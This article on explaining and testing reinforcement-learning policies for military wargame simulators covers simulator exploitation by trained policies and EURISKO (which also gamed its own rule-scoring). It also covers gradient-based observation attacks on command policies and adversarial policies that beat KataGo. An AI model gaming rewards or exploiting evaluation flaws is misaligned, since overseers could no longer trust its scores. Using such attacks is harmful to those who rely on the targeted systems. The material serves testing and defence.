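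A decision tree that people can read can also perform worse than the network it imitates. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compared such trees with their networks on standard control tasks. The tree scored 488 to the network's 500 at balancing a pole on a cart, and 5,023 to the network's 8,898 at making a simulated two-legged cheetah run.

How well a simple model plays does not show how well it explains the trained network. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple statistical model agreed with its network 82.9 percent of the time in one Atari game and still played badly. In another game, a decision tree played better than its network but agreed with it only 54.7 percent of the time, so the tree might be a good replacement for the network but explains it poorly.

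Even a decision tree that matches the policy perfectly gives only conditions and actions, not the purpose of each action. If the tree shows that the policy sends a company north whenever enemy artillery is within range, an auditor still has to work out what the move is meant to achieve.

### Counterfactual simulation

Another way to find out why a system did something is to change the situation and see whether the system still does it. A combat simulator suits this well because it can rerun a battle from any moment.

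*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system that automates the process. A user asks why a vehicle acted as it did, and a language model receives a description of what happened. The model then queries the simulator. A "remove" query reruns the scene without a chosen vehicle, and a "what if" query forces a vehicle to do something else at a given time. AXIS turns each result into text, and the language model drafts an explanation and chooses the next query. After several rounds, the model writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

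The researchers tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios of up to five vehicles. A separate language model rated the explanations. It also used each explanation to predict where the vehicle was heading and what it would do next, a reasonable test of whether the explanation matches the behaviour. Compared with the baselines, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 percent for all five models, and goal-prediction accuracy by 23 percent for four of them.

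The word "perceived" matters because the judge was another language model, which might rate a fluent explanation above a true one. The vehicles also used search-based planning algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show how well AXIS would explain a trained network.

Still, the method comes closest to what a commander would ask. Park and colleagues thought the tank company in OpSim went north partly because of the enemy artillery. They could have tested this with a "remove" query, deleting the artillery and rerunning the battle. If the company still went north, the artillery was probably not the reason.

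However, the answers would be about OpSim rather than real war. If the company went north because the simulator makes tanks too hard to see in that area, the reruns would confirm that the route avoids detection, even though real tanks would be easier to see there. Deleting units can also create situations unlike any in training, and the policy may behave oddly in them for reasons unrelated to the original order. People also can't query every order, so someone has to decide which of a thousand to examine.

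### Concept extraction

The methods described so far explain a policy in terms people already know. Schut and colleagues instead looked inside the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people lack. They started with positions where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

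AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, so each position comes with a line of play that it chose and others that it rejected. As the program considers a position, one layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction v in that space of numbers, and that the chosen line contains more of the idea than a rejected one. For each idea, they solved:

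minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. The product v·z measures how much of the idea is present. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the direction v simple by pushing most entries to zero. For ideas about avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

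Most of the directions the researchers found were useless. To filter them, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed an idea. They kept the idea only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them just as well, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

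The researchers checked that the method found real features of the network by applying it to ideas with known answers. Directions found from labelled positions ordered new cases correctly 99 percent of the time for simple facts about which pieces were on the board, 92 percent for a standard set of strategic themes, and 76 percent for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. When the researchers strengthened a direction inside the network, AlphaZero's moves shifted towards the corresponding idea. This is better evidence than a saliency map, because it shows that the direction affects the program's behaviour.

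Four top grandmasters then studied example positions. In one, most players would capture with a rook to continue attacking on the enemy king's side, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples. People can therefore learn at least some knowledge like that behind move 37.

The method will miss any idea that doesn't correspond to a single direction, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. It also relies on people to interpret what it finds, since the grandmasters received positions and moves and had to work out the idea themselves. Their ratings prove that they can do this, but no army has officers with a comparable record of commanding brigades in battle. An auditor would also need the weights. A policy like OpSim's doesn't look ahead and so produces no rejected lines of play, which means the auditor would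 need some substitute for them.

### Orders in plain words

Möbius and colleagues tried to make the system's output readable from the start. Their simulator, ReLeGSim, which Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces developed, simulates a ground battle in which one side's company-sized units try to take an area that the other side defends.

In the first version, the policy chose among 58,000 possible actions at each step. The team replaced these with sentences of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. An order might tell two companies to attack a particular enemy from the left. The software blocks words that make no sense at the time, such as the name of a destroyed unit. An operator can read each order and overwrite it in real time.

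This helps with capacity, because a person can follow one sentence per step more easily than a stream of small movements. The new version also learned faster, needing about 38 percent as many samples to reach a similar early result. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because hand-written code now carried out the details of each order.

*Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent whose operator can also state a priority in words. The team cut the vocabulary to 22 items, mostly digits and words like "attack". The same policy attacked quickly under one priority and acted to limit its losses under another. Changing the priority is a simple counterfactual test that shows the instruction affects the behaviour.

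Both papers present the interface as a way to gain a comprehensive understanding of the AI's decisions, and the 2022 paper describes the operator evaluating its reasoning. But the sentences are orders, unlike the written reasoning that a language model can produce alongside its answer. Training rewarded the policy for well-formed sentences and for results in battle, but never for giving a reason. Neither paper tests whether the sentences reveal why the policy chose an order. An operator can understand "Attack left" without knowing whether the policy chose the left because a forest hides the approach there or because of a quirk in how the simulator computes visibility.

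The team's dashboard is probably more useful to an auditor. It combines thousands of runs on one map, and it showed that a half-trained policy attacked mostly head-on while the finished one went round to the north or south. According to Möbius and colleagues, it also revealed some behaviour that nobody had noticed, which helped them find weaknesses in the simulator.

### WarMatrix and the record of a wargame

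WarMatrix is new US Air Force software for running wargames. Officers first used it in GE 26, a two-week game in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on March 27, 2026. More than 150 people played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the imagined conflict. In its press release *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), the Air Force credits the software with "transparency, auditability and speed". It also calls the process more traceable because WarMatrix captured decisions, evidence and analytical outputs. Stassis, who covered the game for Military Times, attributed these claims to the Air Force.

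The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a set of briefing slides, lists event logging and outcomes generated by AFSIM, a combat simulator. If Blue loses two refuelling aircraft on the third day, an analyst with a good log can find the order that sent them there, the officer who gave it and the AFSIM run that computed the loss. The analyst can then ask the officer for a reason and follow AFSIM's calculation through its source code.

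Suppose a trained policy recommended where to put aircraft in a wargame. The log would contain the situation the policy received and the position it recommended. It could prove when the recommendation was made and by which version of the software, but it would contain no reason for choosing that position over another. A traceable record therefore gives reviewers access to what happened in the wargame, but they would still need an explanation to understand the model's choice.

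It is unclear how many choices in GE 26, if any, came from a trained model. The slides show a course-of-action generator alongside game theory and reinforcement learning, and list AI generation of plans as development work on a roadmap that runs to 2032. An official quoted by DSEI Gateway said the Air Force also wants to automate adjudication instead of relying on human controllers. When AFSIM replaces an umpire, players lose a person they can question, but analysts can read the code. A trained network that replaced a planner would leave them without a person to question or code they could read.

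Analysts may still be able to explain a decision later if the log contains the policy's exact weights, everything the policy observed and the settings that produced the simulator's chance events. They could then rerun the decision with, for example, one enemy unit removed and see whether the policy chooses differently. Neither the press release nor the slides mention storing all of these.

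## Winning in the simulator and failing outside it

A trained policy can win almost every simulated battle and still give advice that loses a real one, for four main reasons. The reward may leave out something that commanders value. The simulator may compute part of the battle wrongly. The real battle may involve conditions that training never included. Or the enemy may have searched for the policy's weaknesses. The training score looks equally good in all these cases, so developers can't tell from it which problem they have. Fixing one problem also does little to fix the others.

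### Reward, simulator, conditions and opponent

Suppose a reward function counts ground taken and units lost but not fuel. A policy can earn a top score by racing its tanks to the objective, where they arrive with no fuel left to meet a counterattack. This can happen even if the simulator models fuel use correctly. Park and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in OpSim, where they had not yet tried to reward subtler goals such as maintaining supplies or gathering intelligence.

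Developers also have to decide how much each goal counts. In the StarCraft II version of Tiger Claw, crossing the river bed added as many points as losing a unit subtracted. A unit that crosses and then dies therefore has the same effect on the score as one that stays at home, though a commander would not consider those outcomes equal. Goecks and colleagues report that trained policies will sacrifice units if this raises the final score. The team penalised losses for this reason, but found it hard to balance the penalty against the other goals.

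Simulator exploitation means earning reward through behavior that works only because of an error or omission in the simulator. Suppose the simulated enemy never traces shells back to the gun that fired them. The policy learns to park its artillery in one place and fire all day, which in a real war would soon bring return fire.

Even an accurate simulator covers only the conditions its developers put in. If every training battle is fought in dry weather, the policy may send tanks across a river bed that rain has turned to mud. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. Park and colleagues expect several differences between OpSim and a real operation, including wrong assumptions about enemy strength, ground that weather has made harder to cross, and unreliable reports from friendly units. Their method also assumes complete knowledge of every Blue unit during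 the battle, which no real headquarters has.

An enemy can defeat a policy even if the reward and the simulator are sound and the weather is as expected. Suppose the policy sends its reserve towards any column of vehicles that appears in the north. An enemy who has noticed this can drive empty trucks along the northern road and attack in the south. The policy will still send its reserve north, because no opponent in training tried this trick.

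### Tanks on impassable ground

The Army Research Laboratory encountered simulator exploitation early on. Goecks and colleagues found that their learning system was sending armoured units across terrain that was meant to be impassable, because of a deficiency in the simulator. Such an error would change the whole problem in Tiger Claw, where both sides' plans depend on who controls the river bed's few crossing points. If tanks could cross anywhere, they would not need to fight for a crossing.

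Goecks and colleagues say that developers often discover this kind of exploitation only after training, when they study the policy's behaviour. Developers can't detect it from the score, because an exploit raises the score just as a good tactic does. The team found visualisation tools essential for spotting unintended behaviour, but wanted better ones.

Someone watching the simulation on a screen can see that a tank driving through a ravine is wrong. It is harder to notice that the simulator makes Apache helicopters slightly too hard to shoot down, because the resulting helicopter attack is bold, succeeds in the simulation, and looks like good generalship.

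### EURISKO's fleets

Programs were exploiting simulators before modern neural networks existed. In July 1981, a program named EURISKO won a national tournament of Traveller, a space-war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat, who wrote the program at Stanford University, explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that tactics mattered little in most battles and the better-designed fleet usually won.

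EURISKO started with about twenty large ships, close to the fleet the game's designers had calculated was best. It changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules for the next attempt. It simulated about 10,000 battles in total, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

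The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed only 5, but it still had 46 ships when the enemy had none.

Some of EURISKO's advantages came from the wording of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most ships also carried a single laser, which was useless in combat but absorbed damage because of how the rules distributed hits.

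The fleet also included a tiny ship that no reasonable enemy vessel could hit. If the battle went badly, the player could leave that ship in front, withdraw and repair all the others, and start again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

Lenat calls such discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and says that most of what EURISKO found had little to do with real naval design. The next tournament supports this view. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairing damaged ships, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly very fast, unarmoured ships. A real insight into fleet warfare would probably have survived a few rule changes, but the new best design was almost the opposite of the old one.

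EURISKO had a good deal of help from Lenat, who went through its results after every 12 hours or so of running time, removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, though he says it came up with all the innovative designs. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, thinks it more likely that Lenat won himself and used EURISKO for tedious calculations. Either way, a long search through simulated battles produced a fleet that depended on quirks in the game's rules.

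EURISKO also exploited its own scoring system, which rated each rule by how useful it had been. According to Johnson, Lenat noticed that one new rule's score kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule looked for the program's most valuable ideas and entered its own name as their creator.

Lenat said that using loopholes is fair play in a tournament, where the only aim is to win under the published rules. But an army uses the simulator as a stand-in for a real battle, so a plan that depends on the simulator's quirks is worthless or even harmful.

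### Using the search to repair the simulator

The same behaviour makes reinforcement learning a useful way to test a simulator. Engineers usually test it with sensible plans, to see whether they produce sensible results. A learning system also tries millions of orders that no officer would give, and training reinforces any that bring an undeserved reward. Park and colleagues say this helped locate unexpected behaviour in OpSim, and they recommend using what the policy finds to make the simulation more realistic.

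Engineers look through the highest-scoring battles for events that could not happen in a real battle, trace each one to the responsible code, fix the code and train again. The Traveller organisers did much the same between tournaments, and EURISKO then found new loopholes in the corrected rules, so one round of repairs is unlikely to be enough.

The method also mainly finds errors that make bad plans look good. If the simulator wrongly lets tanks cross a ravine, the policy will sooner or later cross it and expose the mistake. But if the simulator wrongly makes a sound bridge collapse under tanks, the policy learns to avoid it, so nobody sees anything strange and the best plan may never appear. To find errors that make good plans look bad, engineers have to compare the simulator with something outside it.

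### The simulation lemma

How much harm can a small simulator error do? A standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, gives an upper limit. Let V be the policy's value, or expected return, in reality, and V̂ its value in the simulator. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the simulator computes rewards exactly. Then, for any policy and starting position:

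|V − V̂| ≤ γε / 2(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest L1 error in the simulator's predictions of what happens next. The L1 error for one situation and one order is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next situation. If a tank really has an 89.5 percent chance of crossing a ford and a 10.5 percent chance of getting stuck, but the simulator uses 90 and 10 percent, the two differences are 0.005 each and the L1 error is 0.01.

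Take γ as 0.99 and ε as 0.01. A policy that earned the full reward of 1 at every step would have a value of 1/(1 − 0.99), so values run from 0 to 100. The bound is:

0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5

An error of half a percentage point in the odds can therefore distort a policy's value by up to almost half the scale.

An L1 error of 0.01 at one step means that the simulator has moved at most 0.005 of the probability from some outcomes to others. At worst, it has moved this from the worst possible future, worth 0, to the best, worth 100. This overstates the value by 0.5, or 0.495 after one step of discounting. The same error can recur at every later step, and with γ at 0.99 the discount weights add up to 100, so the total overstatement can reach 49.5.

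This is a worst case, not a forecast. It assumes that the simulator is wrong at every step, always in the same direction, and that each error makes the difference between total success and total failure. Most real errors are milder. A tank that gets stuck may lose only ten minutes, and an error that favours Blue in one place may favour Red in another.

Still, a single plausible omission from the simulator can make its estimate badly wrong. Suppose a policy earns the full reward of 1 at every step in the simulator, which gives it a value of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. In reality, each step carries a 0.5 percent chance of an ambush that destroys the force and ends further reward. The real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67. The gap of about 33 is smaller than the bound allows, but large enough that a plan that looks excellent in the simulator would be mediocre in reality.

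Planning further ahead makes the problem worse. Lowering γ to 0.9 shortens the planning horizon, and the same L1 error then gives a bound of 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 10, or 4.5 percent of the scale instead of 49.5 percent. A simulator may therefore be good enough to judge the next few minutes of a firefight but poor for judging a campaign.

The lemma is hard to use mainly because nobody knows ε for a war. An engineer can measure how often a tank gets stuck in a particular ford, but the lemma requires the largest error over every situation and every order, including errors in predicting how the enemy will respond.

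### Why the top-ranked plan disappoints

The lemma applies to any policy, including one picked at random. Training picks the policy with the highest simulated score, and that score usually comes partly from a good plan and partly from simulator errors in the plan's favour.

Suppose a staff compares a thousand plans that are all really worth 50 points. The simulator misjudges each one independently, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-ranked plan will score about 66, because it has the luckiest error. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. With only ten plans, the top score would be about 58, so a wider search makes the chosen plan fall further short of its score.

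When a staff uses a simulator to rank a list of plans, the top-ranked plan is often good because real plans differ in quality. But reinforcement learning searches for high scores much more aggressively. Suppose the simulator overrates routes through a ravine. If a slight detour into the ravine raises the score, training adjusts the policy to go further in. The policy moves steadily towards whatever the simulator overrates most.

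The simulator may also score the plan it ranks first too high and the plan that is really best too low. In the worst case the two errors add up, and the chosen plan could fall short of the best by up to 99 points out of 100. With a gap that large, the lemma guarantees practically nothing, so any confidence in the plan has to come from other evidence.

### False reports to a simulated commander

An enemy can deliberately make a learned policy perform worse. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024) tested this on policies that commanded the Blue force in two StarCraft II scenarios. Blue attacked in Tiger Claw and defended in a scenario based on the Army's National Training Center in California.

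The attacker could not move a single unit. It could only alter what the policy saw, as an enemy might by breaking into battlefield sensors. The policy received a picture of the map, 256 by 256 pixels, and 287 other numbers. For each observation x, the attacker calculated a false version x′:

x′ = x + η · sign(∇ₓL)

L measures how far the network's output is from the order it would otherwise have given. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each input number, whether raising or lowering it increases L. The attacker moves every number a small distance η in that direction. Each change is tiny, but they all push the policy away from its original order.

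Dabholkar and colleagues ran 100 battles at each setting. In most cases, the policy's median score fell steeply even at an η of 0.05. They considered 0.1 the best compromise between doing damage and escaping notice. At that setting in Tiger Claw, Blue's aviation finished with 2 percent of its health, while Red's had 77 percent. Blue's units moved back and forth around one spot or headed for areas with no enemy in them. In the defensive scenario, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map instead of pursuing the attackers.

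One policy for Tiger Claw resisted the attack, but it had learned the scenario poorly and scored much lower even without it. The team then stopped another policy's training early, at a similar score, and that policy resisted too. Both networks gave nearly the same orders whatever small changes the attacker made to their inputs. They were hard to fool because they made little use of those inputs, which isn't much of a defence.

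The attacker in these tests had a complete copy of the network and control over its incoming data, and a real enemy would struggle to get both. But Dabholkar and colleagues chose an attack that needs little computation over stronger known ones, and a policy that collapses under it would probably do no better against the stronger ones.

### Adversarial policies in Go

An attacker may be able to defeat a system without touching its data by training an adversarial policy, which learns to beat one particular opponent using only legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such policies against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

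Researchers trained an attacker to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI, using 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the attacker won 99.9 percent of games by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing and trained a new attacker. This one got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late.

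The ring attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have since learned the attack and can use it unaided to beat several top programs.

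Wang and colleagues expected the Go program KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, partly because its self-play training should already have exposed the weaknesses that are easy to find. But in self-play KataGo faced only copies of itself, and they never tried the ring attack that later beat it. A command policy that has beaten every officer on the staff might likewise lose to a much worse general who has found a weakness its training didn't expose.

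Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions containing the ring. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. One used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91 percent of games when KataGo used a moderate level of search. Another built a larger ring and won 56 percent against a later version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

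For the second defence, the team trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all earlier attackers but lost 42 percent of games to the last one at the same high level of search. A separate attacker, which had never trained against the intermediate defenders, used less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute and won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096, so the defence had some effect.

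The team also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network to test whether the original design caused the weakness. A retrained attacker beat it in 78 percent of games.

Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks took a lot. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. An army that wants to prepare its AI's policy for many attacks therefore needs a great deal of computing power to find them.

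Go should be an easy case, with exact rules, a fully visible board and only a few hundred possible moves. But the attackers could also practice without limit against an exact copy of their target, which a real enemy may be unable to do. The original ring attacker won only 2.5 percent of games against the new kind of network. Retraining the attacker raised this to 78 percent. Keeping a policy secret and changing it often should therefore make it harder to exploit, as long as nobody steals a copy.

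### Randomised training

The OpSim experiment repeated one fixed scenario, but randomised training draws new conditions for each battle, such as the weather, the enemy's strength, the reliability of the radios and the range of the sensors. The policy learns to maximise its average return across all these conditions, and cannot rely on any one setting being exactly right.

Varying the simulated conditions is a sensible remedy for conditions missing from training, and it also helps with simulator errors that developers can express as uncertain numbers. If nobody knows how likely a tank is to survive a missile hit, training can use a range of probabilities from low to high. A plan that works only at one end of the range will have a poor average score.

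But people choose the ranges, and randomising the rainfall doesn't fix a simulated enemy that never traces artillery fire, because the simulator lacks that behaviour at every setting. A policy can also score well on average while failing badly in rare conditions. If the radios fail in one training battle out of a hundred, losing every one of those battles lowers the policy's average score by at most 1 percent of the highest possible average. Developers can make rare conditions more common in training, but this somewhat worsens performance in ordinary ones. Goecks and colleagues regard the right amount of variety as an open question.

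Random variation is also weak protection against a deliberate opponent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of its victim's options, as jamming might stop a commander from calling for artillery. Removing options at random during training improved the victim's score from −2.45 to −1.82. Another defence based on random restrictions didn't help, with a score of −2.64. An enemy removes the option the victim needs most at that moment, which random training rarely does.

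### Varied opponents

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a likely cause of KataGo's weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may develop bad habits that neither side exploits. They suggest training against a population of different opponents, which can include some designed only to exploit the main policy, even if they play badly otherwise.

A policy that handles an ambush in open desert may fail against the same ambush in hills. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the environment and the opponent together to find combinations worth practising.

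War also involves people on neither side. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines attacks through apparently neutral participants. It argues that PATROL, an existing defence, doesn't cover these attacks because it assumes a contest between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A command policy trained only on Blue and Red could have a similar problem with refugees on a road or fishing boats that an enemy has paid to be in the way.

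Training against varied opponents is probably the best available way to prepare the AI for an enemy who searches for its weaknesses, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator. An artificial Red commander can use only the tactics that the software allows, and may well learn to exploit the software's errors too. If the simulator wrongly lets tanks cross a ravine, for example, both sides are likely to use that route.

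### Comparison with field data

Engineers can check the simulator against measurements from real vehicles and exercises. They can drive a tank through a ford and replace the simulator's estimated speed with the measured one. They can also start the simulator from a recorded moment in an exercise, give its units the orders that the real units received, and compare the results. This comparison can reveal errors that the policy would never have exposed, such as a sturdy bridge that the simulator treats as weak.

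OpSim's link to command-post software offers a smaller benefit. Park and colleagues propose applying trained policies to live snapshots of the Army's own data, so that a simulated battle would start from units' real positions. This wouldn't make the simulator any better at computing what happens next.

Field data is also scarcest where it is most needed, because exercises mostly record what officers normally do, and the policy was trained without human examples in order to find something else. An army may have years of measurements from the usual road and none from a northern route that only the software has suggested. Engineers can partly fix this by measuring what the policy proposes. They can send a tank company along the northern route, time it, and have observers at the enemy's positions report when they first see it. If the company arrives later or is spotted earlier than in the simulator,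 the engineers correct the simulator and train the policy again.

This works for ground, vehicles and sensors. But in an exercise, friendly soldiers play the enemy and nobody fires live shells at the tanks, so the estimated losses on the northern route would still come from the simulator.

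## Testing the system by running it

Black-box testing evaluates a system only by what it does. Testers give it situations, record what it recommends and count the bad recommendations. They don't need access to its weights or an understanding of the network.

Testers start by defining the conditions in which the army intends to use the system, such as brigade attacks in desert terrain. They choose scenarios that represent those conditions and decide what will count as a failure. Then they run the trials, count the failures and estimate how often the system would fail in use. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the scenarios and defining failure, and running more trials can't make up for a mistake in either.

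### Why win rate is a poor measure

Developers of game-playing programs usually report how often the program wins. For a system that recommends plans, a win rate can overstate or understate the quality of the advice. Blue is much stronger than its opponent in Tiger Claw, so a mediocre plan might win most of the time. In a hopeless battle, the best advice may be to withdraw and save the force, which would count as a defeat in a win-rate test.

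Win rate also doesn't distinguish an easy victory from one in which half the brigade is lost. A 95 percent win rate doesn't show whether the other 5 percent of battles are minor setbacks or the loss of the whole force. Nor does it measure how much the plans differ. A staff chooses from a list of plans, and three nearly identical ones make a poor list, even if each would win.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, and recommends revising the measures during development. Testers can do that between tests, but if they redefine failure after seeing the results, they can explain away any bad result.

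A more useful test is whether each recommendation was acceptable. Testers might count a plan as a failure if its losses exceed what the commander has agreed to accept, or if the staff's own plan does clearly better in the same scenario. Orders that no unit could carry out should also count as failures.

Testers run each plan many times with different random seeds to average out luck. A seed is the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator, and it determines chance events such as which shells hit. Park and colleagues say a simulator for comparing plans should complete at least 30 such runs in under five minutes for each pairing of a Blue plan with a Red one.

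### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n trials without a failure want to know how large p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. The usual threshold is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

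This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record of that length with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 270 | 1.1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3 divided by n. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 0.1 percent from about 3,000 to about 4,700, with no second failure.

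Park and colleagues used the ten evaluation runs in the OpSim experiment to describe how the trained policy fought, and never offered them as a safety test. Blue destroyed the whole enemy force in all ten. If someone treated the runs as a test and counted anything less as failure, ten successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of one battle in four.

More runs would take very little time. OpSim completes 270 runs in about three seconds, so 2,995 would take about half a minute, plus the time the network needs to compute its orders.

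### Seeds and scenarios

That half-minute test would prove very little, because all 2,995 runs would use the same scenario, Tiger Claw. New seeds change the chance events but not the ground, the forces or the enemy's plan. The runs would be good evidence of how chance affects the system's results in Tiger Claw, but they wouldn't show how it would perform in a different battle, such as one in a forest.

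Suppose a policy always succeeds in 80 percent of the scenarios it is meant for and always fails in the other 20 percent. A tester picks one scenario at random and runs it with 2,995 seeds. Four times out of five, the tester sees no failures and calculates a failure rate below 0.1 percent, when the real rate is 20 percent. The tester used 2,995 as n but sampled only one scenario, so n should be 1. The formula then gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the share of scenarios in which the policy fails. Tiger Claw would be even weaker evidence, because nobody chose it at random and the policy had trained on it.

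A better design counts each scenario as one trial and uses the seeds only to average out luck within it. Running each of 2,995 scenarios 30 times makes about 90,000 runs, which would take OpSim about 17 minutes. But if an officer needs a day to write each scenario, writing the full set would take about 12 working years.

A program can generate scenarios much faster by varying the settings, but scenarios that share a map and a set of assumptions may also share a failure. Testers also have no list of future battles from which to draw a random sample. A bound of 0.1 percent therefore applies only to the scenarios they chose, and someone still has to argue that real battles will resemble those scenarios.

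### Combinatorial coverage

A policy may cope with rain and with jammed radios but fail when both occur together. Combinatorial testing selects scenarios so that every combination of a given size appears at least once. With two possible values each for the ground, the light and the radios, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Ground | Light | Radios |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Working |
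| Dry | Night | Jammed |
| Wet | Day | Jammed |
| Wet | Night | Working |

For a larger problem, a program lists every pair that needs covering, then keeps adding the test that covers the most uncovered pairs until none remain. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the size of the problem. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair.

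The table never combines wet ground, night and jammed radios, so testers would miss a failure that needs all three. They can instead test every combination of three conditions, but this takes more tests. This usually works well in ordinary software, because most known faults there depend on only a few conditions at once.

In a guidebook on testing AI systems during development, the US Department of Defense, or DoD (2025), warns that covering sets of this kind may not be sufficient for machine learning. Test pilots know that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but for most learned systems, testers have no theory for predicting where such changes will occur. A policy might handle a weak enemy and a strong one but fail against one of intermediate strength. The DoD adds that statistical methods which interpolate between tested points tend to make learned systems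 look more predictable than they are.

Coverage also gives no failure rate, because the tests include rare combinations as often as common ones.

### Adaptive stress testing

Testers can also search for failures directly. Adaptive stress testing uses a second learning system to find the most likely way for the tested system to fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tried it on a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

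The second system controls the disturbances, which in this experiment were the manoeuvres that pilots made on their own initiative. At each step it chooses a disturbance x in situation s and receives this reward:

- log p(x|s) for each step before the end, where p(x|s) measures how likely the disturbance is
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is how close the aircraft came to each other

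Unlikely disturbances earn less because the logarithm of their probability is lower. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure earns the highest total. The distance d guides the search towards near misses before it has found any failure.

The US aviation regulator supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden. The team could still test it by having a search algorithm choose the simulator's random seeds. To return to an earlier moment, the search replays the same seeds from the start. It then tries new seeds from that point, focusing mostly on the sequences that have scored well. Testers could examine a supplier's command policy in the same way without seeing its weights.

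Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and, in 18 of them, found cases where the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, the system gave all three pilots the same climb rate to follow, so the aircraft converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

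Adaptive stress testing has worked on other aviation software too. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report that it found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and that those failures were more likely to occur.

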